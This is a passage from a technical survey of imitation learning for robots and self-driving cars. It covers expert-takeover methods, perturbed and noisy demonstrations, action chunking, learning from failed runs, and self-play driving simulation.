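These requests save expert time, but people find it more tiring to supply isolated actions on demand than to drive continuously. Rapidly switching control between person and machine can also make the vehicle unstable. The system also has to learn to estimate risk, and if neither the expert nor the policy has failed yet, it has no examples of which states lead to failure.

### Learning from the moments when nobody takes over

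HG-DAgger discards everything the policy did before the takeover. Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), which Spencer and colleagues introduced in 2020, also learns from those stretches. It assumes that the expert considers some state-action pairs good enough, and takes over as soon as the policy departs from them. EIL therefore treats a stretch of driving without a takeover as approval of what the policy did.

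The method learns a score Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s, where higher is worse, and the policy picks the action with the lowest score. A threshold B separates acceptable from unacceptable. Training sorts the record into three groups and penalises any score that contradicts the expert's behaviour:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{accepted steps:}\quad & \max\big(0,\ Q(s,a)-B\big)\\
\text{steps just before a takeover:}\quad & \max\big(0,\ B-Q(s,a)\big)\\
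\text{steps under the expert's control:}\quad & \textstyle\sum_{a'}\max\big(0,\ Q(s,a)-Q(s,a')\big)
\end{aligned}$$

In the last line, a is the expert's action and a′ ranges over the alternatives, so the penalty is zero only when no alternative scores higher than a.

Suppose a car drives itself for 40 steps, and the expert then takes over for 10. If the engineer treats the last 15 steps before a takeover as bad, the record contains 25 accepted steps, 15 rejected steps and 10 expert steps to copy. HG-DAgger would keep only the 10 expert steps.

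Spencer and colleagues prove that the first two penalties alone can teach a policy to stay out of trouble almost as well as any policy of its type could, even if the expert only makes emergency stops and never demonstrates what to do instead. The proof assumes convex losses, as DAgger's does. Training only on the recoveries has no such guarantee, because a policy could copy every recovery perfectly and still drift towards the wall each time.

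The test of EIL used a real one-tenth-scale car, which had to get round a sharp right-hand corner. At each step the car chose among 64 short manoeuvres. Each method started with very bad settings and one full demonstration.

| Method | Expert samples until collision-free | Total samples until collision-free | Jerkiness of final steering | Average distance from obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | More than 1,680 | More than 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 m |
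| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 m |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 m |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 m |

After 24 demonstrations, cloning still hadn't produced a policy that reliably avoided collisions. EIL needed 311 samples from the expert, or about a minute of control. At the same sampling rate, the car drove for less than four minutes in total, with the expert watching throughout.

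HG-DAgger avoided collisions after even less data, but its final policy weaved because its training set consisted largely of abrupt recoveries. EIL also learned from the expert's implicit approval of the smooth stretches, and its steering was about 38% less jerky.

The method got its knowledge about danger from the researchers as well as from the minute of expert control. The score was a weighted sum of a few quantities the researchers had chosen, including the distance to the nearest obstacle and whether a manoeuvre crossed a boundary. The method had to learn the weights, which is far easier than learning from camera images that walls are dangerous. The test also covered only a single corner and an expert whom the researchers had trained to take over consistently.

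The last column of the table is less encouraging, because the EIL policy stayed only 0.396 metres from obstacles on average, while the human driver stayed 0.675 metres away. EIL rewards a policy for staying within what the expert will tolerate, and an expert may tolerate much smaller margins than they would keep themselves.

### How strict the expert should be

In simulation, Spencer and colleagues replaced the person with a program, varied how readily it took over, and found that an intermediate setting worked best. A very strict expert kept the policy from making mistakes and seeing a variety of states, so the expert had to supply more samples. A very lax expert almost never took over, so the policy received neither corrections nor demonstrations.

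In 2021, Spencer and colleagues also ran a test with an inconsistent expert in CarRacing, a simple driving game. The expert was a neural network that often gave very different scores to scenes that looked alike, so it sometimes accepted bad driving and rejected good driving. EIL and HG-DAgger learned faster than DAgger at first but then stopped improving. The researchers suggest that a novice human might have a similar effect.

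### Robots that make coffee and fold laundry

Developers now use takeovers to train much larger policies. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of two robot arms. The team first trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations of many tasks. For each new task, they then fine-tuned it on demonstrations of that task and let it practise on real robots.

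Some practice attempts ran unaided. In others, an expert watched and could take control remotely to correct a mistake. People marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and a second network learned to predict from the camera images how many steps remained until success, with a large penalty for failure. The training method, called RECAP, uses these predictions to judge the robot's actions:

$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+49} r_k + V(o_{t+50}) - V(o_t)$$

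The reward r_k is −1 for each ordinary step, and V(o) is minus the number of remaining steps the network predicts from observation o. Suppose it predicts 400 remaining steps at one moment and 330 steps remaining 50 steps later. Then A is −50 − 330 + 400 = 20, so the robot is 20 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the second prediction is 380 instead, A is −30 and the robot is 30 steps behind.

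RECAP marks an action as positive if its advantage, A, is above a threshold, which the team generally set so that about 40% of the practice data qualified. The policy trains on all the data, good and bad, with the mark as an extra input. When the robot is working, this input is set to positive. RECAP also marks every expert correction as positive, on the assumption that experts always correct well.

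| Task | Unaided attempts | Attempts with corrections | Result after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 per round, two rounds | None | Success above 90% after one round; 50% more successes per hour after two |
| Varied laundry | 450 | 287 | Successes per hour more than doubled; failures roughly halved |
| Double espresso | 414 | 429 | Success above 90%; successes per hour more than doubled; failures roughly halved |
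| Cardboard boxes | 600 per round, two rounds | 360 per round | About 90% success in folding and in labelling; successes per hour doubled |

The baseline is the same model fine-tuned on demonstrations alone. In longer runs, the robots made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours.

This took much more expert effort than EIL's single corner. Box assembly alone involved 720 supervised attempts. If each had lasted the full ten minutes allowed, an expert would have spent 120 hours watching, but would have been in control for only part of that time.

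None of these results shows how much the corrections contributed. The robots improved at folding T-shirts and shorts without corrections, so practice with marked outcomes can help by itself. Amin and colleagues also tested whether RECAP could remove one specific fault, folding a shirt with its collar face down. Success reached 97%. The main text says the robots learned this without corrections, but the appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections.

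Amin and colleagues expect less from corrections than DAgger's theory suggests. Taking over disrupts the task, and even experts can't do it with consistent quality or use it to improve subtle qualities such as overall speed. Once a policy folds laundry almost as fast as the expert, the expert has little left to correct. They see corrections mainly as a way to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it wouldn't find alone.

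### What an early takeover hides

A label records the expert's action but not the reason for it. Suppose a learned controller lets the plant's tank rise to 80% at normal flow. An operator who fears flooding and one who cares only about the product would both open the valve, so the engineer can't tell from the label which kind of operator supplied it. Their labels would differ at double flow, so the engineer can use DAgger to tell them apart, but only if somebody runs the policy at double flow.

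Takeovers also prevent the failures that would show whether they were needed. Suppose a driving policy approaches a junction 1,000 times, and a supervisor takes over in 50 of those approaches. Without the takeovers, 20 of the 50 would have ended in a crash. The log contains 50 takeovers and no crashes, so an engineer who sees only the log can't tell how many crashes the supervisor prevented.

A takeover can even make a dangerous moment look safe. If an expert rescues a robot and the attempt succeeds, a network trained on final outcomes learns to associate the moments before the rescue with success. RECAP could make this error, because it labels whole attempts as successes or failures and can keep the robot's own actions from rescued attempts. Its unaided attempts make the error less likely, since nobody rescues the robot in those. EIL avoids the error by treating the steps before a takeover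 as bad, whatever happens afterwards.

Supporters of takeover data can reply that the timing of a takeover is evidence about danger. A driver who lets the policy come within half a metre of a kerb but takes over five metres from a cliff has revealed that the cliff is worse. A log of the driver's own careful trips would not show where the driver's tolerance ends. EIL's results on the model car suggest that a policy can learn from the timing of takeovers.

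EIL uses only part of that information. It places both the kerb and the cliff above the same threshold but doesn't require a higher score for the cliff. A method that also learned from the size of the margin would have to separate the effect of danger from the effects of the supervisor's attention, reaction time and trust in the machine. The CarRacing test shows that inconsistency alone can limit learning.

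The timing of a takeover also reflects only what the expert believes is dangerous. If a supervisor takes over whenever the policy approaches a parked lorry, the policy learns to avoid parked lorries, and the supervisor never lets it continue long enough to show whether the fear was justified. Physical Intelligence could let its robots fail unaided hundreds of times because a dropped coffee filter or a badly folded shirt does little harm, but a supervisor in a real car can't let the policy drive towards a pedestrian to see whether it brakes.

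## Perturbing the demonstrations so that recoveries are recorded

An engineer can record recoveries without handing control to an unfit policy. The engineer pushes the system slightly off course while the expert is in control, and logs the expert's correction. The push can be real, such as a random nudge to the steering, or synthetic, such as a camera image altered to look as if the car had drifted. With a synthetic push, the engineer also has to work out what the expert would have done.

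### Twenty centimetres of drift

Suppose a policy observes only the car's distance to the right of the lane's centre, y, in centimetres. Once a second it chooses how far to move the car sideways, using the rule

$$\text{move} = -k\,y$$

With k = 0.5, the car moves halfway back to the centre each second. If the driver never leaves the centre, y and the move are both zero in every record, so every value of k fits perfectly.

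Suppose the trained policy has a small flaw that adds 2 cm of rightward movement every second. With k = 0.5, the car never gets more than 4 cm from the centre. With k = 0, its steering doesn't depend on its position, and it is a metre off after 50 seconds. With k = −0.1, it steers away from the centre and is a metre off after about 19 seconds. The engineer can't tell from the driver's records which of these policies the training produced.

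If the engineer shifts the car 20 cm to the right and the driver moves it back 10 cm in the next second, that single record gives k = 0.5. A larger shift gives a more precise estimate. If the recorded 10 cm move is off by up to 1 cm, the estimate lies between 0.45 and 0.55. After a shift of only 2 cm, the driver would move back 1 cm, and the same error could put the estimate anywhere from 0 to 1.

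### Shifted images and side cameras

Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, from around 1990, describes this gap in the training data for ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted van. To fill it, software shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, as if the van were up to 1.25 metres to one side or pointing up to 6 degrees off course. The software labelled each new image with the steering that would bring the van back to the point the driver had been heading for. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a second version, in which the software made seven shifts to each side in steps of 25 cm.

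After about five minutes of human driving at 4 miles per hour, ALVINN could steer at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. But one network, trained on a dirt road with a ditch on the right, learned to steer by the ditch and swerved from side to side when it drove in the opposite direction. Shifting the images could not have exposed the problem, because the ditch stayed on the right in every copy.

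Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, used real side views for the same purpose at NVIDIA. Cameras to the left and right of the central one recorded the view it would have had from two off-centre positions. Software generated the views in between by treating everything below the horizon as flat ground, which distorted cars, poles and trees. The team labelled each altered image with the steering that would return the car to its proper position in two seconds.

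With about 72 hours of driving data, the network steered for about 98% of the time on a typical local trip, not counting lane changes and turns onto other roads. Bojarski and colleagues say that without such images the car would slowly drift off the road, but they report no comparison with a network trained without them.

### Noise in the expert's controls

*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) adds random noise to the expert's commands during the demonstration, so the expert has to keep recovering from small errors.

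The noise should resemble the errors that the imitator will make. Laskey and colleagues start with a few demonstrations, train a first policy and compare its actions with the expert's:

$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t}\big(\hat\pi(x_t)-\pi^*(x_t)\big)\big(\hat\pi(x_t)-\pi^*(x_t)\big)^{\top}$$

Here x_t is the state at step t of a T-step task, π̂ is the imitator and π* is the expert. The matrix Σ̂ describes how large the imitator's errors are in each control and how errors in different controls correlate. DART adds noise with this pattern to the next demonstrations, scaled to the error expected of the final policy. If the imitator makes large steering errors but small pedal errors, DART mostly disturbs the steering.

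Laskey and colleagues prove that, over T steps, the imitator's total loss in its own states differs from its total loss on the demonstrations by at most T√(D/2), where D measures how poorly the expert's recorded runs cover the imitator's. Without noise, D is infinite whenever the imitator disagrees with the expert, but noise makes it finite. The guarantee is still weak. The loss can't exceed 1 per step, so the bound is uninformative once D reaches 2.

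The experimental results are stronger. On four simulated robots, DART matched DAgger, while plain cloning fell short on two of them. DART also made data collection much safer. On Humanoid, a simulated human figure, the noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5%, whereas the policies DAgger ran earned over 80% less than the expert.

Four people then taught a real robot to clear a path to a mustard bottle in a crowded cupboard. Each policy trained on 40 demonstrations, the first ten without noise. Plain cloning succeeded in 49% of tests and DART in 79%. Doubling the scale of the noise lowered DART's success rate to 72%, possibly because the people found it harder to demonstrate well.

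### Sixty days of driving in ChauffeurNet

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) tested how much synthetic perturbations could improve a driving policy at Waymo. They had about 60 days of continuous human driving, which they give as 30 million examples in their introduction and about 26 million when describing their experiments. The lower figure matches 60 days at five examples a second. Even with this much data, plain cloning produced a policy that got stuck behind parked cars on narrow streets or hit them.

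Bansal and colleagues trained a driving policy on drawings of the scene from above, which are much easier to alter than photographs. They moved the middle of a recorded path by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth curve back to the original path. They gave these examples a tenth of the normal weight so that the policy wouldn't learn to swerve.

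Some of the altered paths hit other cars or left the road, and Bansal and colleagues kept them on purpose. They had added a collision loss,

$$L_{\text{collision}} = \frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x,y} B(x,y)\,\mathrm{Obj}(x,y)$$

where W and H are the width and height of the drawing. B is the predicted probability that the car covers a given point, and Obj is 1 wherever there is another road user. The loss is therefore high when the two overlap. The human drivers never crashed, so a policy that has learned to predict their paths produces almost no overlaps for this loss to penalise. The altered paths bring them back. A similar loss penalises leaving the road.

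But the ordinary imitation loss still rewards copying a path that ends in a crash. Bansal and colleagues halved the weight of this loss in one version and switched it off for a random half of the examples in another. In all versions, they also hid the car's past motion in half of the examples, so that the policy couldn't learn to stop at a stop sign only when it was already slowing down.

They tested each version in 20 simulated variations of each situation:

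| Training | Recovering from a displaced start | Passing a parked car |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Never recovered | Hit it about half the time, sometimes got stuck |
| With altered paths | Recovered in the slower half of cases | Hit it about half the time |
| With altered paths and new losses | Recovered in the slower half of cases | Hit it about half the time |
| The same, with half the imitation weight | Always recovered | Hit it about half the time |
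| The same, with imitation switched off at random | Always recovered | Hit it 10% of the time |

Altered paths alone taught the policy some recovery, but not how to avoid a parked car. It learned that only when training also penalized collisions and didn't always let imitation override the penalty. The last version wasn't best at everything. Behind a slow car, it twice tried to overtake at high speed and grazed the edge of the road. Every version hid past motion, so the tests can't show how much that helped.

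Plain cloning predicted the human drivers' paths more accurately than the last version but drove much worse. Bansal and colleagues then tested the last version in a real car, where it handled turns and stop signs. They judged it not yet fully competitive with conventional motion planning.

### When errors fade by themselves

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, explain when an engineer needs disturbed demonstrations and when a change to the policy is enough. The answer depends on stability. Take two runs of the same machine, with states x and x′ and actions u and u′. The machine is stable if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that, at every step t,

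$$\lVert x_t-x'_t\rVert \le C\rho^{\,t-1}\lVert x_1-x'_1\rVert + C\sum_{k=1}^{t-1}\rho^{\,t-1-k}\lVert u_k-u'_k\rVert$$

The effect of any difference between the runs, whether in the starting state or in an action, fades at a steady rate. With C = 1 and ρ = 0.8, an action error of 1 has an effect of at most about 0.1 ten steps later. If there is an error of 1 at every step, their combined effect never exceeds 5.

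A marble in a bowl is open-loop stable, meaning that it is stable without any feedback, whereas a broom balanced on a hand is stable only while somebody keeps reacting to it. Many robot arms behave like the marble if the policy chooses target positions and a fast built-in controller moves the arm to them.

### Acting without looking

Simchowitz and colleagues proved that a cloned policy's own reactions can make errors grow exponentially, even in a stable system. Action chunking suspends those reactions by having the policy choose several actions from one observation and carry them all out before observing again. Meanwhile, the system's natural stability shrinks the error.

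Suppose a bad reaction multiplies the error by 10 at the start of each chunk, and each step without feedback then shrinks it by 20%. After a five-step chunk, the error is 3.3 times its original size, so it grows from chunk to chunk. After an 11-step chunk, it is 0.86 times its original size, so it shrinks. If the reaction multiplied the error by 100 instead, 21 steps would be enough. Zhang and colleagues prove that the necessary chunk length grows only logarithmically with such constants. With long enough chunks, the imitator's total error is at most a fixed multiple of its error on the expert's data, however long the task. The proof assumes that the policy would be stable in some model of the system, which need not be accurate.

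The policy must also carry out the whole chunk. If it predicts 16 actions but observes again after the first, it is still reacting at every step. In a simulated task where a robot arm hangs up a tool, carrying out more actions per observation improved success up to a point, and by far more than predicting more actions did. The expert was a program that had access to the full state and always took the same action in a given state, so hidden information and human pauses can't explain the gain.

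However, stability may not be the main reason chunking helps in practice. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* compares it with a delayed policy, which receives a new observation at every step but acts on one from several steps earlier. On 90 simulated tasks, ordinary policies succeeded 69% of the time, chunked ones 89% and delayed ones 94%. Acting on older observations, which contain less accumulated error, was therefore enough to match the benefit of chunking on these tasks. But on the tool-hanging task, the delayed policy succeeded 52% of the time and the chunked one 75%. The paper attributes this difference to chunked policies learning to predict each action from several delays, which works like averaging several models.

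Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested whether deviations shrink on their own by nudging one action in 12 simulated tasks and replaying the rest. Over 24 steps, the deviation clearly shrank by half or more in at most 5.5% of the states tested for any task. It clearly doubled or worse in 3% to 31% of states, depending on the task, and did neither in the rest. The deviation also rarely shrank when the policy received a new observation at every step. Goyal concludes that policies need explicit training on disturbed states and the actions that recover from them.

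### Why noise works in an unstable system

If the system is like the broom, errors grow when left uncorrected, and no training method can rule out exponential growth using only the expert's undisturbed data. Zhang and colleagues therefore add noise of a fixed size in a random direction to each of the expert's actions in half of the demonstrations, and leave the other half undisturbed. They collect all the data once, before training, and never run the imitator to decide what to record.

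This works because the imitator's errors enter the system through the same controls as the noise. For small noise of size σ, the spread of the disturbed states around the expert's path is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta x_t\,\delta x_t^{\top}\big] \approx \sigma^2 W_t$$

where δx_t is the deviation from the path and the matrix W_t describes how strongly a nudge to the controls moves the state in each direction. The directions in which errors grow fastest are also those in which the noise spreads the data most, so the expert demonstrates the most varied corrections there. Directions that hardly respond get little data, but errors in them matter less. The data therefore don't need the full excitation that an engineer would need to identify every part of a plant.

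Zhang and colleagues prove that, with the undisturbed half included,

$$\text{error when acting} \le \frac{cT}{\sigma^2}\times\text{error on the mixed data}$$

where both errors are sums of squared differences and c does not depend on the task's length T. Growth is thus at most proportional to T instead of exponential. The σ² reflects the same effect as in the lane example, where a 20 cm shift pinned down k ten times as precisely as a 2 cm shift. The expert must be able to recover from disturbances, and both the system and the policies must respond smoothly. The noise also can't be so large that this smooth approximation breaks down.

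The dataset includes undisturbed runs because constant noise can keep the expert off the exact path. A policy could then match every disturbed record and still be wrong on the path itself. The log must also record the action the expert intended, without the noise, or the policy learns to copy the disturbances.

### HalfCheetah and Humanoid

Zhang and colleagues tested this on the simulated robots HalfCheetah and Humanoid, with demonstrations of up to 300 steps. DAgger and DART received the same number of demonstrations, divided into five rounds so that both methods could adapt to the imitator.

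On HalfCheetah, simple noise at a high enough level performed about as well as DAgger and DART, and clearly better than plain cloning. On Humanoid, it reliably gave good results, while DAgger and DART sometimes did worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that DAgger did worse because it collected data with poor early policies, and DART because it concentrated its noise too narrowly. They left error bars out of the Humanoid plot, so it is hard to judge how large the advantage is.

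Other tests on HalfCheetah supported the theory. Action chunking performed very badly, as expected in a system that isn't stable by itself. Noise of size 1 moved each control by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. With this much noise, training on the disturbed actions severely hurt performance, while training on the intended actions improved it. The share of undisturbed runs made little difference once there were enough disturbed ones.

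Laskey and colleagues had found, by contrast, that simple noise did badly in their tests and led to unsafe policies. The amount of noise probably explains much of the disagreement. Laskey and colleagues' noise had a standard deviation of 1 in each of Humanoid's 17 controls, for a typical total size of about 4. Zhang and colleagues used at most 0.25. Even if simple noise doesn't need DART's careful shaping, it still needs to be a sensible size.

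Noise injection is hard to combine with action chunking. During a long chunk, the expert reacts to disturbances that occur after the policy's observation, so the later actions in the chunk appear random given that observation. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* raises another problem, which arises when the expert's actions depend on what happened earlier. The disturbances become part of that history and can obscure what the expert was trying to do.

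### How far a push can reach

All these methods record corrections near the expert's usual path. In the lane example, shifting the car by 20 cm records how the driver returns from 20 cm. At two metres, the same rule would move the car a metre sideways in one second, but a driver might brake instead. As with DAgger's labels, the record also omits the reason for the correction, since the driver would probably steer back the same way beside a meadow or a cliff.

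Stronger disturbances take the system further from the states the expert normally visits, but the expert may not recover from them. For Humanoid, Zhang and colleagues set the upper noise limit at the level where early falls cut the recorded steps to about 80% of the maximum. Those falls do no harm in a simulator. A plant manager may accept a small test signal but not a disturbance that could shut down the plant, and random nudges to the steering on a public road would endanger other people. In a hospital, the equivalent would be giving a patient the wrong dose to record how the doctor corrects it.

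Synthetic pushes avoid the danger, but they require someone to know what the expert would have observed and what the right response would have been. For a car that is slightly off-centre, one can calculate the observation from camera geometry and the response from a simple steering rule. No comparable formula predicts a patient's later blood tests after a different dose. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) describes a method for robots that needs no such formula, because it trains a model on the demonstrations to generate new observations with matching actions. How much the new observations vary depends on the demonstrations, so a model trained on a very steady expert generates little variation.

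## Adding failures: accident data, negative examples and practice in simulation

Perturbed demonstrations show how the expert recovers from small errors, but engineers can't safely stage serious crashes with real cars to collect data. To teach a policy about large errors, they have to add failures, either from records of failed runs or by letting the policy fail in a simulator.

### Learning from a failed run without copying it

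Behavioural cloning can't use a failed run unmodified. If a recording shows a robot driving into a door frame, the policy learns to drive into door frames. A learned simulator doesn't have this problem because its task is to predict the crash, so accident videos could go straight into the training data of the neutral driving model. The recipe for AREX-2, the research agent, avoids the problem by leaving failed rounds out of the training loss.

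A policy can also learn from failures through values, which are estimates of future reward. Fatemi and colleagues used them to trace deaths back through hospital records. A collision brings a penalty, which lowers the value of the action just before it and, to a lesser extent, of the steps that led there. The policy can then learn to prefer high-value actions without copying a failed one.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, apply this principle to a wheeled robot that has to cross a cluttered room without a map, using a laser scanner to sense obstacles. They sort the recorded steps into a set S, from runs that reached the goal, and a set C, from runs that ended in a collision. The method builds on implicit Q-learning, which also did well on the simulated polymer reactor. Its two main losses are

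$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}_{S\,\cup\,C}\Big[\big(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big], \qquad L_\pi = -\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[e^{\beta\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))}\,\log\pi(a\mid s)\Big]$$

Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s, V(s) is the value of the state, r is the reward for the step, and s′ is the next state. With γ = 0.99, later rewards count slightly less. The value networks train on both sets, but the policy π copies only actions from S. The exponential gives more weight to actions that are better than usual for their state, and β sets the strength of this weighting. A third loss trains V and penalises underestimates more than overestimates, so V ends up somewhat above the average value of the recorded actions.

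Suppose one successful run passed through the middle of a doorway, another passed close to the frame, and several failed runs clipped the frame. The collisions lower the value of passing close. If that value falls to 2 below V and β is 1, the close pass gets a weight of about 0.14 in the policy's training, compared with 1 for an action whose value equals V.

The data came from an earlier navigation policy in a simulated room. A tenth of its 200,000 recorded steps belonged to runs that ended in a collision. Wang and colleagues drew only 1.5% of each value-training batch from those runs, or about four steps in 256, because too many failures might have made the policy excessively cautious. They then tested four kinds of training in three simulated rooms:

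| Training | Reached the goal | Collided | Collided in the hardest room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, successes only | 82.2% | 13.1% | 30.7% |
| Implicit Q-learning, successes only | 83.3% | 12.3% | 27.4% |
| Implicit Q-learning, all data mixed | 80.8% | 14.8% | 32.4% |
| Failures used for values only | 85.3% | 10.9% | 25.3% |

As the principle predicts, mixing the failures into the policy's training gave the worst results, and using them only for values gave the best. But the differences are small. Three trials of 50 tasks per room make 450 runs, so the rates for cloning and for the new method correspond to about 59 and 49 collisions, a gap that chance alone could produce. On two physical robots, one wheeled and one four-legged, the new method completed routes on which the others collided or got stuck, but Wang and colleagues show individual routes and give no success rates.

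Another limit of this design is that the policy trains only on states from successful runs. Failures can change which successful action it prefers, but it has no example of what to do in states that only failed runs reached, such as when the robot is already wedged against the door frame.

### Inferring a cost from runs marked as bad

Wang and colleagues could write down a penalty for collisions. In other tasks, nobody can specify the cost of each action, but people can identify bad runs, such as drives in which the driver ran red lights. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) infers a cost from such examples. The method needs a small set of runs marked as undesirable and a large, unsorted set of safe and unsafe runs. Runs in both sets must perform the task well.

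A neural network gives every state and action a cost between 0 and 1. Training repeatedly takes a short stretch from a marked run and another from an unsorted run, adds up the costs in each, and calls the totals C_bad and C_other. The predicted probability that the marked stretch is the worse one is

$$P = \frac{e^{C_{\text{bad}}}}{e^{C_{\text{bad}}}+e^{C_{\text{other}}}}$$

Training pushes P towards 1. If the marked run's total cost is 3 and the unsorted run's is 1, P is 0.88, and if the totals are equal, P is 0.5. Raising the cost of an action that is equally common in both sets doesn't help tell them apart, so high costs should end up on actions that are more common in the marked runs. Some unsorted runs are as bad as the marked ones, and training on those pairs wrongly treats the unsorted run as better, but on average the unsorted runs cost less.

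A second network learns Q_c, the total future cost after an action. The policy then minimises

$$L = -\log\pi(a\mid s)\;+\;\alpha\,Q_c\big(s,\pi(s)\big)$$

The first term is ordinary cloning of the unsorted runs, and the second penalises actions that lead to high costs later. The weight α rises automatically when the policy's actions have higher estimated costs than the recorded ones.

Burnwal and colleagues tested this on six simulated tasks. In three of them, a robot had to move as fast as possible without breaking a speed limit, and in the others it had to circle, reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. They marked 50 high-cost runs per task and removed all reward and cost labels. By their measure, the resulting policies were nearly 2.8 times as safe as the best competing method's, averaged over the tasks. They were about as safe as policies from a method given the true rewards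 and costs. Plain cloning of the unsorted runs earned high rewards but also high costs.

The inferred costs were close to the true ones on three tasks and only partly right on the other three. On the goal and button tasks, the policies kept costs low but earned less reward than a version of OSIL that used the true cost, which suggests that the inferred cost made them avoid some harmless behaviour.

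### The dangers that the bad examples must cover

Results on the circling task got steadily worse as the number of marked runs fell from 50 to 20, 10 and 5. Burnwal and colleagues explain that fewer runs cover fewer kinds of bad behaviour, and warn that the policy may not learn to avoid a danger that is missing from the examples. If an engineer marked only the shifts in which the plant's tank overfilled, nothing in the examples would show that letting the tank run dry is also a mistake.

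This condition is strict, as a test with different bad examples shows. When some of the marked runs were bad only because the robot achieved little, none of the methods learned a safe policy. A robot can achieve little in many ways, such as standing still or wandering off, and the small set of marked runs contained too few dangerous ones.

The marks also depend on someone's judgement, and Burnwal and colleagues caution that the policy can pick up that person's biases. OSIL's results declined as random labelling errors increased, but it still did better than its competitors even with a fifth of the marked runs replaced by ordinary ones.

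A truly careful expert leaves nothing to mark, so the bad examples have to come from another operator, another plant or a simulator.

### One bit per failure

A policy that practises in a simulator can produce its own bad examples. In *Arrive and Survive*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) show that the policy needs little information about these examples. Their method, Safe-CRL, learns to reach goals and receives one bit of safety information, which indicates whether the run ended in a failure such as a fall.

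It extends contrastive reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns from whatever places it reaches. If a run passes through a doorway, training treats the doorway as a goal that the earlier actions achieved. A robot that lunges through the doorway and falls over therefore gets as much credit as one that walks through and stays upright. Early in training most runs end in a quick fall, so training may keep reinforcing the movements that make the robot fall.

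Li and colleagues correct this with a quantity they call survival mass. If a run lasts L more steps before a failure, its survival mass is

$$Z = 1-\gamma^{L}$$

With γ = 0.99, a run that fails after 10 steps has a Z of about 0.10, while one that lasts another 500 has a Z of about 0.99. The method multiplies each run's contribution to the value network's loss by Z, so short runs count for less. It also trains a small network to predict Z for any action and adds log Z to the action's score. That subtracts about 2.3 from an action that leads to a fall in 10 steps and almost nothing from one that leads to 500 more steps upright. In separate tests of the two changes, adding log Z accounted for most of the improvement.

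Safe-CRL survived longer than the original method on all 12 simulated tasks, which had slippery floors, pits or moving obstacles. It also spent more time at the goal. A humanoid robot crossing a field of pits lasted 647 of 1,000 steps on average, up from 112, and reached the goal in 67% of runs, up from 31%.

Because of its caution, Safe-CRL reached the goal in fewer runs than before on five of the six tasks with a four-legged robot. In the largest maze, for example, survival rose from 300 steps to 768, but the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 62% to 52%. Li and colleagues also count these results as improvements because the robot stayed at the goal for much longer when it got there, though a user who needs the robot to arrive might disagree.

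Safe-CRL applies only where a failure ends the run. Training it also requires many failures, so it can't be done on a real plant or a public road.

### Driving practice at scale

Driving researchers have combined logs with practice for several years. An early example is BC-SAC, from *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) by Lu and colleagues. According to *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, BC-SAC added reinforcement learning to imitation on real logs to make driving more robust in dangerous situations.

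Some newer systems don't use imitation. In self-play, copies of one policy control many road users in the same simulation and learn by driving among each other. The policy in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* practised for 1.6 billion kilometres in a simulator called GIGAFLOW. It beat earlier results on nuPlan without using human data. A single machine with eight graphics processors generated 42 years of driving per hour, so ten days of training amount to about 10,000 years of driving.

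The simulated road users differed in turning radius and in how closely they followed traffic law. According to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), GIGAFLOW also varied the reward weights during training, which exposed the policy to many driving styles. The resulting policy drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which a car crashed or left the road. But the other cars in that test also came from self-play, so the result measures how well the policy drives among cars that behave like it.

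GIGAFLOW's result has been difficult to reproduce. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt with open software called PufferDrive, as a step towards driving in the Estonian city of Tartu. The models did not reach GIGAFLOW's performance, but the researchers had also changed the training, so this was not a strict replication. *TerraZero* (2026) reports that another self-play system scored above GIGAFLOW's 93.8 on nuPlan.

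### The reward behind DriveZero

Xiaomi's system has two parts, a teacher called DriveRL that practises in simulation and a camera-based student that copies it. Like the program in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, the teacher is given the exact position of every road user. Each training run starts from a scene in a real driving log, and the goals come from the human driver's later positions or nearby lanes. The teacher chooses every action after that and never trains on the human driver's actions. Training used 196,608 simulated worlds at once on 96 graphics processors for about 21 hours, or about 330 years of driving.

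The careful drivers' logs contained few emergencies, so the simulator created them. It selected 3% of the vehicles ahead of the car and, every fifth of a second, gave each a 5% chance of braking hard. A selected vehicle therefore braked after four seconds on average, which gave the policy plenty of practice at responding.

*DriveZero* gives the reward for each step as

$$r_t = h_t + (1-d_t)\Big(g_t+\frac{1}{110}\prod_{k=1}^{6}q_{t,k}\Big)$$

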